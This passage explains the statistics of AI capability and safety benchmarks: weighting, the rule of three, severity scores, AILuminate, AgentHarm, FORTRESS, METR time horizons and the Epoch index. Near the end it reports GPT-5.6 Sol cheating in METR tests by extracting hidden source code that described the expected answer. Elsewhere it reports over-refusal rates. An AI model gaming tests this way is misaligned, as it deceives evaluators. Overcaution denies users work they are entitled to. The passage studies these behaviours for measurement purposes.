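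The mix of items also affects tests of guard models, which read an agent's steps and flag the unsafe ones. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examined a dataset with 72 harmful interactions, averaging 7.29 steps each, and 125 harmless ones, averaging 1.65. The harmful ones therefore make up 37% of the interactions but 72% of the steps. F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe steps it caught. One guard model's F1 was 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction counted equally. The average of its accuracy on unsafe steps and its accuracy on safe steps barely changed (0.754 and 0.776), because that average gives each type of step half the weight, whatever the mix.

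Weighting groups equally also limits how much a large prompt set with a low failure rate can pull down the overall rate. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) takes the simple mean of unsafe rates on three sets of 602, 313 and 2,000 prompts. If the rates were, for example, 12%, 9% and 3%, the mean would be 8%, whereas pooling all the prompts would give 5.5%. According to a warning in the paper, its software averages whichever scores are present. In this example, the mean would fall to 6% if the first score were missing.

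Missing runs need more care in a safety test than in a capability test, because recording them as zero counts them as safe rather than as failed. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, leaves missing and unreadable runs out of the denominator and reports coverage separately. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 runs, loses 100 and finds 20 failures in the other 900. The failure rate is 2.2% if the lost runs are left out and 2.0% if they are recorded as safe, but it would be 12% if all of them had failed.

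### Any failure and the worst failure

Some tests have a stricter rule, under which a model passes only if it has no failures at all. If each item has the same failure probability $p$ and the items are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ items is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Items | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
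| 5,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% |

If a single failure means failing the test, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 60% chance of passing a 50-item test, while a model that fails 0.1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing a 5,000-item test. Pass-or-fail results are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same suite.

A worst-case rule reports the most severe outcome on a scale, so adding items can make the result worse but never better. Unlike averages, both rules are clone invariant: copying an item along with its score doesn't change the result, because the copy adds no new failure and no worse outcome. The result can still change if the model answers the copy separately, since it then has another chance to fail.

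Correlated failures change these probabilities a lot. Suppose the 1,000 items consist of 50 families of 20 near-copies, and the model fails either a whole family or none of it. With $p$ = 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure falls from 63% to 4.9%, because the model has only 50 independent chances to fail. The expected number of failures is still one, but about 95% of tests would have no failures and the rest would have at least 20.

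With weaker correlation, the result is somewhere in between. If the correlation within each family is 0.2, the formula for similar tasks in the section on weights gives a family of 20 items the same weight as about 4.2 independent items, so the 1,000 items are worth about 210 independent items for estimating the failure rate.

### What a test without failures can show

A clean result doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, an evaluator can ask which $p$ would produce no failures in $n$ items only 5% of the time:

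$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in n items, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 1% after 300 items without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000.

Medical researchers know this as the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug companies use it to meet regulatory requirements when a side effect never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For a sample of 30, the rule gives 10%, close to the exact value of 9.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers a more general formula that lets researchers choose the confidence level. For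 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to an automated grader. If it misses one unsafe response in five, the bound on the true failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. Correlation between items raises the bound more. For the 50 families that fail as a unit, the bound is 3/50, or 6%, rather than the 0.3% obtained by treating all 1,000 items as independent.

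By the same arithmetic, measuring very high reliability requires many tasks. A researcher at METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% success, instead of the usual 50%, would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than METR's whole suite of about 230. The estimate fits the rule of three, since 300 tasks without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Even 300 tasks may be too few to separate similar models. A model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail three of them, but a model that fails 2% of the time would also fail three or fewer in about 15% of tests.

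The tasks must be diverse because a narrow set may leave out the kind of task the model fails at in real use. They also need far fewer faults than current benchmarks have. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR's method would give every model a 99% horizon of zero.

Some industries aim for much lower failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

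### Repeated attempts at one item

If a model succeeds on an item with probability $p$ at each independent attempt, its chances over $k$ attempts are

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.9, the chance that at least one of $k$ = 5 independent attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed is 59%. Pass@k matters when somebody can check the answers, and the chance that all succeed matters when the system has to work every time.

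In a safety test, $p$ is often the probability of an unsafe response. A person who wants harmful help and can keep asking needs only one such response, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one in $k$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 1%, that chance reaches 63% after 100 attempts.

An evaluator has to calculate the probability of at least one unsafe response in repeated attempts for each prompt before averaging. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses in 1% of all attempts on a suite of 1,000 prompts. If it always fails on the same 10 prompts, 100 attempts at each prompt will produce unsafe responses on 1% of the prompts. If every prompt has a 1% chance of failure at each attempt, about 63% of the prompts will produce at least one unsafe response in 100 attempts. In the first case, a developer could fix the model by dealing with those 10 prompts.

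In practice, evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $m$ attempts at an item, the unbiased estimates for $k$ attempts are

$$1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

These are the chances that $k$ attempts picked at random from those recorded include at least one success, and that all $k$ are successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and $k$ = 5, they are 100% and 22%. Putting the observed rate of 0.8 into $p^k$ would give 33% for the second chance. This shortcut overestimates on average.

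Rabanser and colleagues use a separate measure of whether a model behaves the same way each time. For each task they calculate $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that task, and then average over tasks. The value for a task is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because a model that always fails also scores 1, the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

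### Weighting failures by severity

A plain failure count treats a rude reply and a deleted database as equals. To separate them, Rabanser and colleagues give each violation of a rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. If an agent commits several violations in one task, only the worst counts. Their safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

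An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. One severe failure therefore counts as much as four minor ones, which seems far too lenient if "severe" includes destroying a customer's data.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average for a similar reason. An agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would look excellent in an average, so they treat safety as a hard constraint and report it separately.

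They also report the average severity of the tasks that contain a violation. This average leaves out harmless tasks, so additional minor violations can lower it even though the agent behaves worse. Suppose an agent commits 10 high-severity violations in 1,000 tasks, for an average severity of 1. If it also commits 30 low-severity violations in other tasks, the average falls to 0.44. The safety score correctly worsens, from 0.99 to 0.98.

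*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) found that ignoring severity can also mislead people who compare defences for AI agents. One defence lowered the attack success rate but made the worst outcomes more severe. Another had an attack success rate of 0% but still let through an action outside the agent's permitted scope.

A combined score for usefulness and safety can also take severity into account. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) counts violations by severity and multiplies the agent's score for completing the task by its score for respecting limits. An agent that finishes everything but has a safety score of 0.2 gets 0.2, whereas an average would give it 0.6. Higher completion can still offset lower safety when the scores are multiplied. For example, an agent with full completion and 0.9 for safety gets the same score as one with perfect safety and 0.9 for completion.

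### Three safety benchmarks

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the AILuminate benchmark, which tests general-purpose chatbots and comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association with members from industry and academia. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents carry out openly malicious tasks. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to requests that threaten national security or public safety, and whether they refuse harmless requests on the same subjects.

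| | AILuminate | AgentHarm | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 12,000 private prompts per language | 440 tasks, in four variants of 110 behaviours | 500 public adversarial prompts, each with a benign partner |
| Item score | Violating or not | Share of grading criteria met, from 0 to 1 | Share of 4–7 yes/no questions that indicate harm |
| Groups | 12 hazards | 11 categories of 10 behaviours | 3 domains |
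| Severity weights | None | None | None |
| Final rule | Violation rate, turned into a grade | Average harm score, with refusal rate separate | Average risk score, with over-refusal separate |
| Effect of doubling the suite with items that no model fails | Rate halves, but its ratio to the reference stays the same | Harm score halves | Risk score halves |

#### AILuminate

A system's overall grade depends on its percentage of violating responses across all hazards. MLCommons divides this percentage by that of a reference system. The grade is Very Good if the ratio is 0.5 or less, Good if it is above 0.5 but below 1.5, Fair if it is at least 1.5 but below 3, and Poor if it is 3 or more. Excellent is the only grade with an absolute limit, which is 0.1% violating responses. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately on the same scale.

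MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two results as the reference. At least two such systems therefore always earn Good or better.

The ratio protects the middle grades well against dilution. Suppose a system has 480 violations in 12,000 prompts (4%) and the reference has 240 (2%). The ratio is 2, so the grade is Fair. If MLCommons added 12,000 prompts on which neither system fails, the rates would fall to 2% and 1%, but the ratio and the grade would stay the same. If the reference instead failed 120 of the new prompts and the tested system failed none, the ratio would fall to 1.33 and the grade would rise to Good.

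The limit for Excellent has no such protection. A system with 20 violations in 12,000 prompts has a rate of 0.17% and does not qualify. If another 12,000 easy prompts were added and the system still had only 20 violations, its rate would be 0.08% and it would qualify.

A relative grade can also change even if the tested system doesn't. If the reference system's failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, a system that stays at 2% drops from Good to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and want the standard to rise with it. Anyone comparing grades from different years should look at the percentages too.

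Grading errors affect the two kinds of limit differently. MLCommons uses several language models together to grade responses and tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they often flag safe responses. Grading the reference system the same way cancels only part of this error, though Ghosh and colleagues argue that it cancels most of it. Suppose the true violation rates are 3% for a tested system and 1% for the reference, a ratio of 3, which earns Poor. If the grader also flags 2% of safe responses, the measured rates are 4.9% and 3.0%, and the ratio of 1.7 earns Fair. False alarms pull every ratio toward 1, which helps systems that are less safe than the reference and hurts safer ones. They can also make Excellent impossible to earn, because a grader that flags just 0.2% of safe responses would give a perfect system about 24 violations in 12,000, twice the limit.

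According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models earned ratings of Good or Very Good in normal use, but every model tested did worse against prompts designed to get around its safeguards. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells readers not to rely on the benchmark alone to assess safety.

#### AgentHarm

Each behaviour in AgentHarm has a detailed and an open-ended version, each with and without a hint, which makes four variants. Every category has 10 behaviours and therefore 40 tasks, so the item-weighted and group-weighted averages are the same on the full set. If a model showed no harmful behaviour on any of the 440 tasks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.7% on its rate of harmful behaviour. But the variants of each behaviour are closely related, so it is safer to quote the bound of 2.7% that comes from counting only the 110 behaviours.

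The harm score gives partial credit and depends on an agent's competence as well as its willingness. An agent scores 0.5 if it refuses half the tasks and completes the rest perfectly, or if it never refuses but meets half the criteria on each task. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore report refusals separately and calculate a second score on only the tasks that the agent did not refuse. They also include benign versions of the tasks to check the agent's ability.

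An "easy" task can therefore be one that the agent readily refuses or one that it can readily complete. If the average harm score is 0.40 on 440 tasks, adding 440 tasks that the agent always refuses at the start would reduce it to 0.20. Adding 440 tasks that the agent is willing to do and finds simple could raise it to 0.70. A model can also get a worse harm score than its predecessor merely because it is more capable, even if it refuses just as often.

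*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a later study that used AgentHarm, explains that the refusal rate counts a task as refused if the agent refuses at any point in the run. A run in which the agent takes several harmful steps before refusing can therefore count as a refusal and still have a harm score above zero.

#### FORTRESS and over-refusal

A model that refused every request would get the best possible risk score in FORTRESS but the worst possible over-refusal score, because it would also refuse every benign prompt. Among the 26 models that Knight and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score (14.09 out of 100) and the highest over-refusal score (21.8). DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score (78.05) and refused less than 1% of benign prompts.

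Scale AI's public *Fortress* leaderboard ranks models by risk alone and shows over-refusal in parentheses, so a model that refused everything would come first. Adding easy pairs would also make both scores look better. If a model scores 20 on each, another 500 pairs that it handles perfectly would bring both down to 10. Models tested on the same new set would keep their order, but a model that scored 15 on the old set would wrongly look worse than one that scored 10 on the new set.

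Some newer benchmarks combine the two kinds of error. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which covers cybersecurity requests, uses

$$J = \text{correct compliance rate} + \text{correct refusal rate} - 1$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or refuses at random scores 0. Each rate has its own denominator, so adding benign items cannot hide failures on hazardous ones, though adding easy items of the same kind still can. If a model complies with 95% of benign prompts and fails on 20 of 200 hazardous ones, $J$ is 0.85. Adding the 1,800 easy hazardous prompts from the opening example would raise it to 0.94.

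*RefusalBench* (2026) compared this measure with the plain refusal rate on biology prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but had a $J$ close to zero, so it barely distinguished between requests it should refuse and ones it should answer. Grok 4.20 had a higher $J$ than Claude Opus 4.7 although it refused about half as often. This is good evidence against using refusal rates to measure safety. But $J$ gives a percentage point of wrongly refused benign requests the same weight as a percentage point of wrongly answered hazardous ones, and few people would accept that weighting for the most dangerous requests.

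A successor to FORTRESS adds severity weights. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, compare models' responses in English and Korean, with a weight $w_i$ of 1, 2 or 3 for each criterion. If $y_i$ is 1 when the response meets harmful criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, a task's risk is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the final score is the average of $r$ over tasks, multiplied by 100. Because each task's weights add up to its own denominator, they rank harms within a task but don't make a dangerous task count for more than a mild one. Suppose one task has three criteria of weight 1 and another has three of weight 3. A model that fails only the mild task scores 50, and so does one that fails only the severe task. Dividing all the weighted failures by the total weight would give them 25 and 75.

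The results also show why a risk score should be reported with an over-refusal score. On tasks without references to a particular country, 12 of 14 models had lower risk scores in Korean than in English. Refusals also rose, even for benign prompts, where they roughly doubled in some cases. General caution therefore explains part of the apparent gain in safety, but not all of it, because the drop in risk scores remained significant for 12 models when Lee and colleagues looked only at harmful requests that the models had answered.

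### One grade or a limit for each hazard

Ghosh and colleagues want a single top-level grade because many readers face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy or release a system. If the benchmark doesn't combine the results for different hazards, these readers must do so themselves, probably with less thought. A pooled result is also more precise because it uses more prompts. At a violation rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.09 percentage points with 12,000 independent prompts and 0.31 with 1,000.

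The main objection to pooling is that good results on one hazard can offset bad results on another. Suppose two chatbots each violate the standard on 1% of prompts, spread over 12 hazards of equal size. The first has a violation rate of 1% on every hazard. The second has no violations on 11 hazards and a rate of 12% on suicide and self-harm. Both get the same overall grade, even though the second is unsuitable for an app for teenagers.

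AILuminate also reports a grade for each hazard, so an attentive reader would notice a poor result on one of them, but a reader can ignore these grades. An evaluator could instead set a maximum failure rate for each hazard and fail any system that exceeds one, whatever its average. Severity weights make severe failures count for more, but if the weights are finite, enough good results elsewhere can still outweigh a severe failure.

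Separate limits are a form of worst-case rule, so they get harder to satisfy as hazards are added. If a system truly meets all 12 limits but has a 5% chance of failing each one by chance, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one. With 24 hazards, that would rise to 71%. Evaluators can reduce these false alarms by using more prompts per hazard, or by failing a system only when strong evidence shows it is over a limit.

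For the most serious hazards, it makes more sense to require strong evidence that a system's failure rate is below the limit, and that takes a large test. If a system has no failures on about 1,000 prompts for a hazard, we can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Certifying a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Few hazards need that much testing, so a reasonable design would set strict limits for those few and use a pooled grade for the rest.

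Setting a separate limit for each hazard doesn't prevent dilution within a hazard. If all 2,000 prompts in the opening example concerned the same hazard, a 2% limit would fail the system on the original 200 prompts but pass it on the longer list. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to specify which prompts it applies to, or at least how difficult they must be.

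## Fitted ability scales and time horizons

When a model takes a harder test, its average falls even though the model is the same. Schools face this problem when students sit different exams, and *item response theory* was developed to compare such students, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. It assumes that each score depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $b_i$ with probability

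$$P(s_i = 1) = \sigma(\theta - b_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_i)}}$$

An AI model has a 50% probability of solving an item whose difficulty equals its ability. A model with ability 0 should solve about 73% of items with difficulty −1 and 27% of items with difficulty +1. These two scores are 46 percentage points apart, but an evaluator who knows the difficulties would estimate an ability of 0 from either one.

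The same correction works when maintainers add items. In an earlier example, a model solved 80 of 100 items and then 15 of 50 harder ones, so its average fell from 80% to 63.3%. If the first 100 items all have difficulty 0, the model's ability is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the new items all have difficulty 2.23, a model with that ability should solve 30% of them, or 15 of 50. This matches the model's result, so its fitted ability stays at 1.39.

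Predictions depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would change none of them. The evaluator therefore has to fix a zero point before comparing values from different fits.

### Why the total is enough in the Rasch model

If every model takes the same items, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as their totals do. For a model with total $T$, the probability of its particular pattern of successes and failures is

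$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_i(\theta-b_i)}}{1+e^{\theta-b_i}} = e^{\theta T}\times e^{-\sum_i s_i b_i}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta-b_i}}$$

The first factor depends on the scores only through $T$. The second depends on which items the model solved but doesn't contain $\theta$, and the third doesn't contain the scores at all. Once the evaluator knows the total, the pattern of successes therefore adds no information about ability. The best-fitting ability $\hat\theta$ is the one at which the expected total equals the observed total:

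$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(\hat\theta - b_i)$$

The right side rises with $\hat\theta$, so a higher total always gives a higher ability estimate. A model that solves only the 50 hardest of 100 items gets the same estimate as one that solves only the 50 easiest. Solving only the hardest items would suggest that the difficulties are wrong or that the Rasch model doesn't fit.

A model that solves every item has no finite estimate, because any ability could be raised to fit the results slightly better.

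Many applications add a slope $a_i$ for each item, so that success depends on $a_i(\theta-b_i)$. Items with steeper slopes separate models of similar ability more sharply. Ability is then estimated from the weighted sum $\sum a_i s_i$ instead of the total. Solving an item with slope 2 adds four times as much to this sum as solving one with slope 0.5, so two models with the same total can get different ability estimates.

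### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* uses a similar model, but the difficulties come from people. METR times skilled professionals on its tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and uses the logarithm of that time as the task's difficulty. It then fits a curve to each AI model's success rates:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve for that model. The 50% time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model takes, and AI models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

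The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. With a slope of 0.6 (using natural logarithms), the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

METR fits each model separately, so a model's horizon can change when a task is added to the suite, but not when another model is added to the chart. For example, suppose a model solves 10 of 20 one-hour tasks, so its horizon is one hour, and the slope stays fixed at 0.6. The table shows the model's new horizon after one more task with the same weight as the others.

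| Length of added task | Predicted success | Horizon if it succeeds | Horizon if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 92% | 62 min | 44 min |
| 1 hour | 50% | 70 min | 51 min |
| 60 hours | 8% | 81 min | 58 min |

A success raises the estimated horizon and a failure lowers it, but an expected result on a task much shorter or longer than the horizon barely changes the estimate. For example, a one-minute task adds little information when a model with a one-hour horizon solves it. The information from a task is measured by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted chance of success. For this model, it is 0.25 for a one-hour task and 0.07 for a one-minute or 60-hour task. The shortest tasks in METR's suite take about a second. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and the same slope, each of these tasks gives about 1/150 as much information as a 12-hour task.

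Repeating a task adds less information than adding a new one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so more attempts at the same tasks would mostly have repeated the earlier results.

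#### When a failure raises the horizon

METR estimates the slope for each model along with the horizon, so better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. In March 2026, METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

A few failures on very short tasks can raise the estimated time horizon because of the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so the failures make it fit badly, and a flatter curve fits better. Opus 4.6 has many results on tasks shorter than its horizon and few on longer ones, so the flatter curve can cross 50% at a much longer task length without contradicting much data. A total or average of success rates can't behave this way, because turning a failure into a success never lowers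 it.

A short task far below a model's limit is thus unimportant only while the model succeeds on it. Of the alternative curves METR fitted, those with one common slope for all models best predicted results on unseen task families. If that common slope stays the same, turning a model's failures into successes can't lower its horizon.

### The January 2026 change of suite

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, changing the task in some cases and the human time in others. The other 102 tasks, 45% of the new suite, carried over unchanged. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect.

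METR ran five models on the old tasks with the new software, so the effects of the new tasks and the new software can be separated for some models. The table gives all horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | | 3.6 | −57% |
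| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose by 31 minutes, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Using the new software with the old tasks shortened the horizon by 19 minutes, and changing the tasks then added 50 minutes, or 19%. The overall rise therefore understates the effect of the new task suite.

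This split is only approximate, because it includes random variation between runs. For o3, the new software gave a horizon 16 minutes shorter on the old tasks but 3 minutes longer on the new ones (119 minutes against 116 in METR's comparison). The 19-minute drop for Opus 4.5 could also be partly random.

The new suite kept these six models in the same order but changed the gaps between their horizons. Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. Most new estimates were within the old 95% confidence intervals. The exception in the table is the November version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

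Progress also looked faster, because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. If so, the population of tasks changed along with the sample.

### Long tasks and the correction of March 2026

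The change more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's time horizon, lowering the upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks under timed conditions, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

This is a problem for a model like Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon. With a slope of about 0.6, which fits METR's figures for the model, the curve predicts a 37% success rate at 30 hours. The suite therefore has no tasks that the curve predicts the model will almost always fail, and such tasks are needed to limit how far to the right the curve can stretch. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

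A few tasks can then have a large effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR removed them, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of long research-engineering problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Still, *How to game the METR plot* raises the concern that a developer could try to train for such a small set.

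The lack of long tasks also made an error in METR's code more serious. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on $\beta^2$, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so correcting the error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to make weak models' 50% horizons too short. The January figures all predate the correction, so they aren't directly comparable with figures published after it.

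In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

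#### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Counting cheating runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes gave over 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

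Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task within the rules, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs is fair only if the remaining tasks are representative, and here it left several informative long tasks with no data. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

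An average would be much less sensitive to this choice. If a model cheated on 10% of its runs, its average could differ by at most 10 percentage points between the first and third treatments. The horizons differ by a factor of more than 20. When a model appears to solve most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% within the suite's range of task lengths, so the horizon has to be extrapolated. This is a milder form of the problem with the Rasch model, which assigns infinite ability to a perfect score.

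METR's view that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models therefore relied on its scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon needs a human time for every task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead estimate difficulty from the AI models' own results. Their method also lets an evaluator compare models that took different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks together. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

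$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. Ho and colleagues estimated all of these together from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A benchmark with a wide range of item difficulties tends to have a shallow slope, because its score rises gradually as models improve.

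Each of the 1,324 inputs is one model's average score on a whole benchmark. In the original version, the number of items in a benchmark did not directly affect the influence of that average. MMLU has about 16,000 questions and the old FrontierMath Tier 4 had 50, but each contributed one score per model. Adding items to a benchmark could change a model's estimated capability only by changing average scores on that benchmark.

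How items are grouped matters. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. A group-weighted average has the same flaw. Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because item-level results were unavailable for many benchmarks.

The current version of the ECI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so the number of items affects the results indirectly. Suppose models' scores on two benchmarks differ from the curve by about 10 percentage points because of the models' particular strengths and weaknesses. For a model near 50%, a test with 50 independent items has about 7 points of random error, while a test with 5,000 has less than 1. If the slopes are equal, the short test then has about two thirds of the influence of the long one. Adding items to the long test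 would leave its influence almost unchanged.

The slope has a larger effect. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, but a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 more on ARC-AGI. If both benchmarks were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would have about seven times as much influence as a WeirdML score on the ECI estimate for a model near that difficulty. Scores close to 0% or 100% on either benchmark have little influence on the estimate because a wide range of capabilities can produce them, according to Epoch AI.

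#### Why old values change

Because of the joint fit, a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested the model, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. New results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty or slope, which affects every model with a score on that benchmark. For example, if several models that do well elsewhere score badly on a new benchmark, its estimated difficulty rises, and an older model's score on it then implies higher ability.

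Epoch AI also fixes two points on the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose their raw capabilities are 1.0 and 3.0, and a third model's is 4.0. The third model's ECI is then

$$130 + 20 \times \frac{4.0-1.0}{3.0-1.0} = 160$$

If new results raise GPT-5's raw capability to 3.2, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but the third model falls to 157.3 even though its own raw capability is still 4.0. This rescaling can't change the order of models, but changes to the benchmarks' slopes can, because they change the relative influence of the scores. A model's ECI therefore depends on other models' results, unlike its average or its METR horizon.

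### How much dependence on the suite remains

If an item response model is correct, using harder or easier items doesn't change the ability that the evaluator is estimating. In this sense, fitted scales remove dependence on the test suite, but only if a single ability determines success on every item and the item difficulties are correct.

The first requirement fails when a model is better at some subjects than at others. If a model has an ability of 2 in coding and 0 in mathematics, and every item has difficulty 1, it should solve 73% of the coding items and 27% of the mathematics items, so its fitted ability depends on the proportion of items from each subject.

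| Coding items in the suite | Expected average | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 38% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 62% | 1.47 |

A second model with an ability of 1.2 in both subjects would lead in the first two suites and trail in the third. An average would produce the same reversal. A fitted scale corrects for the difficulty of the items but not for their subject matter.

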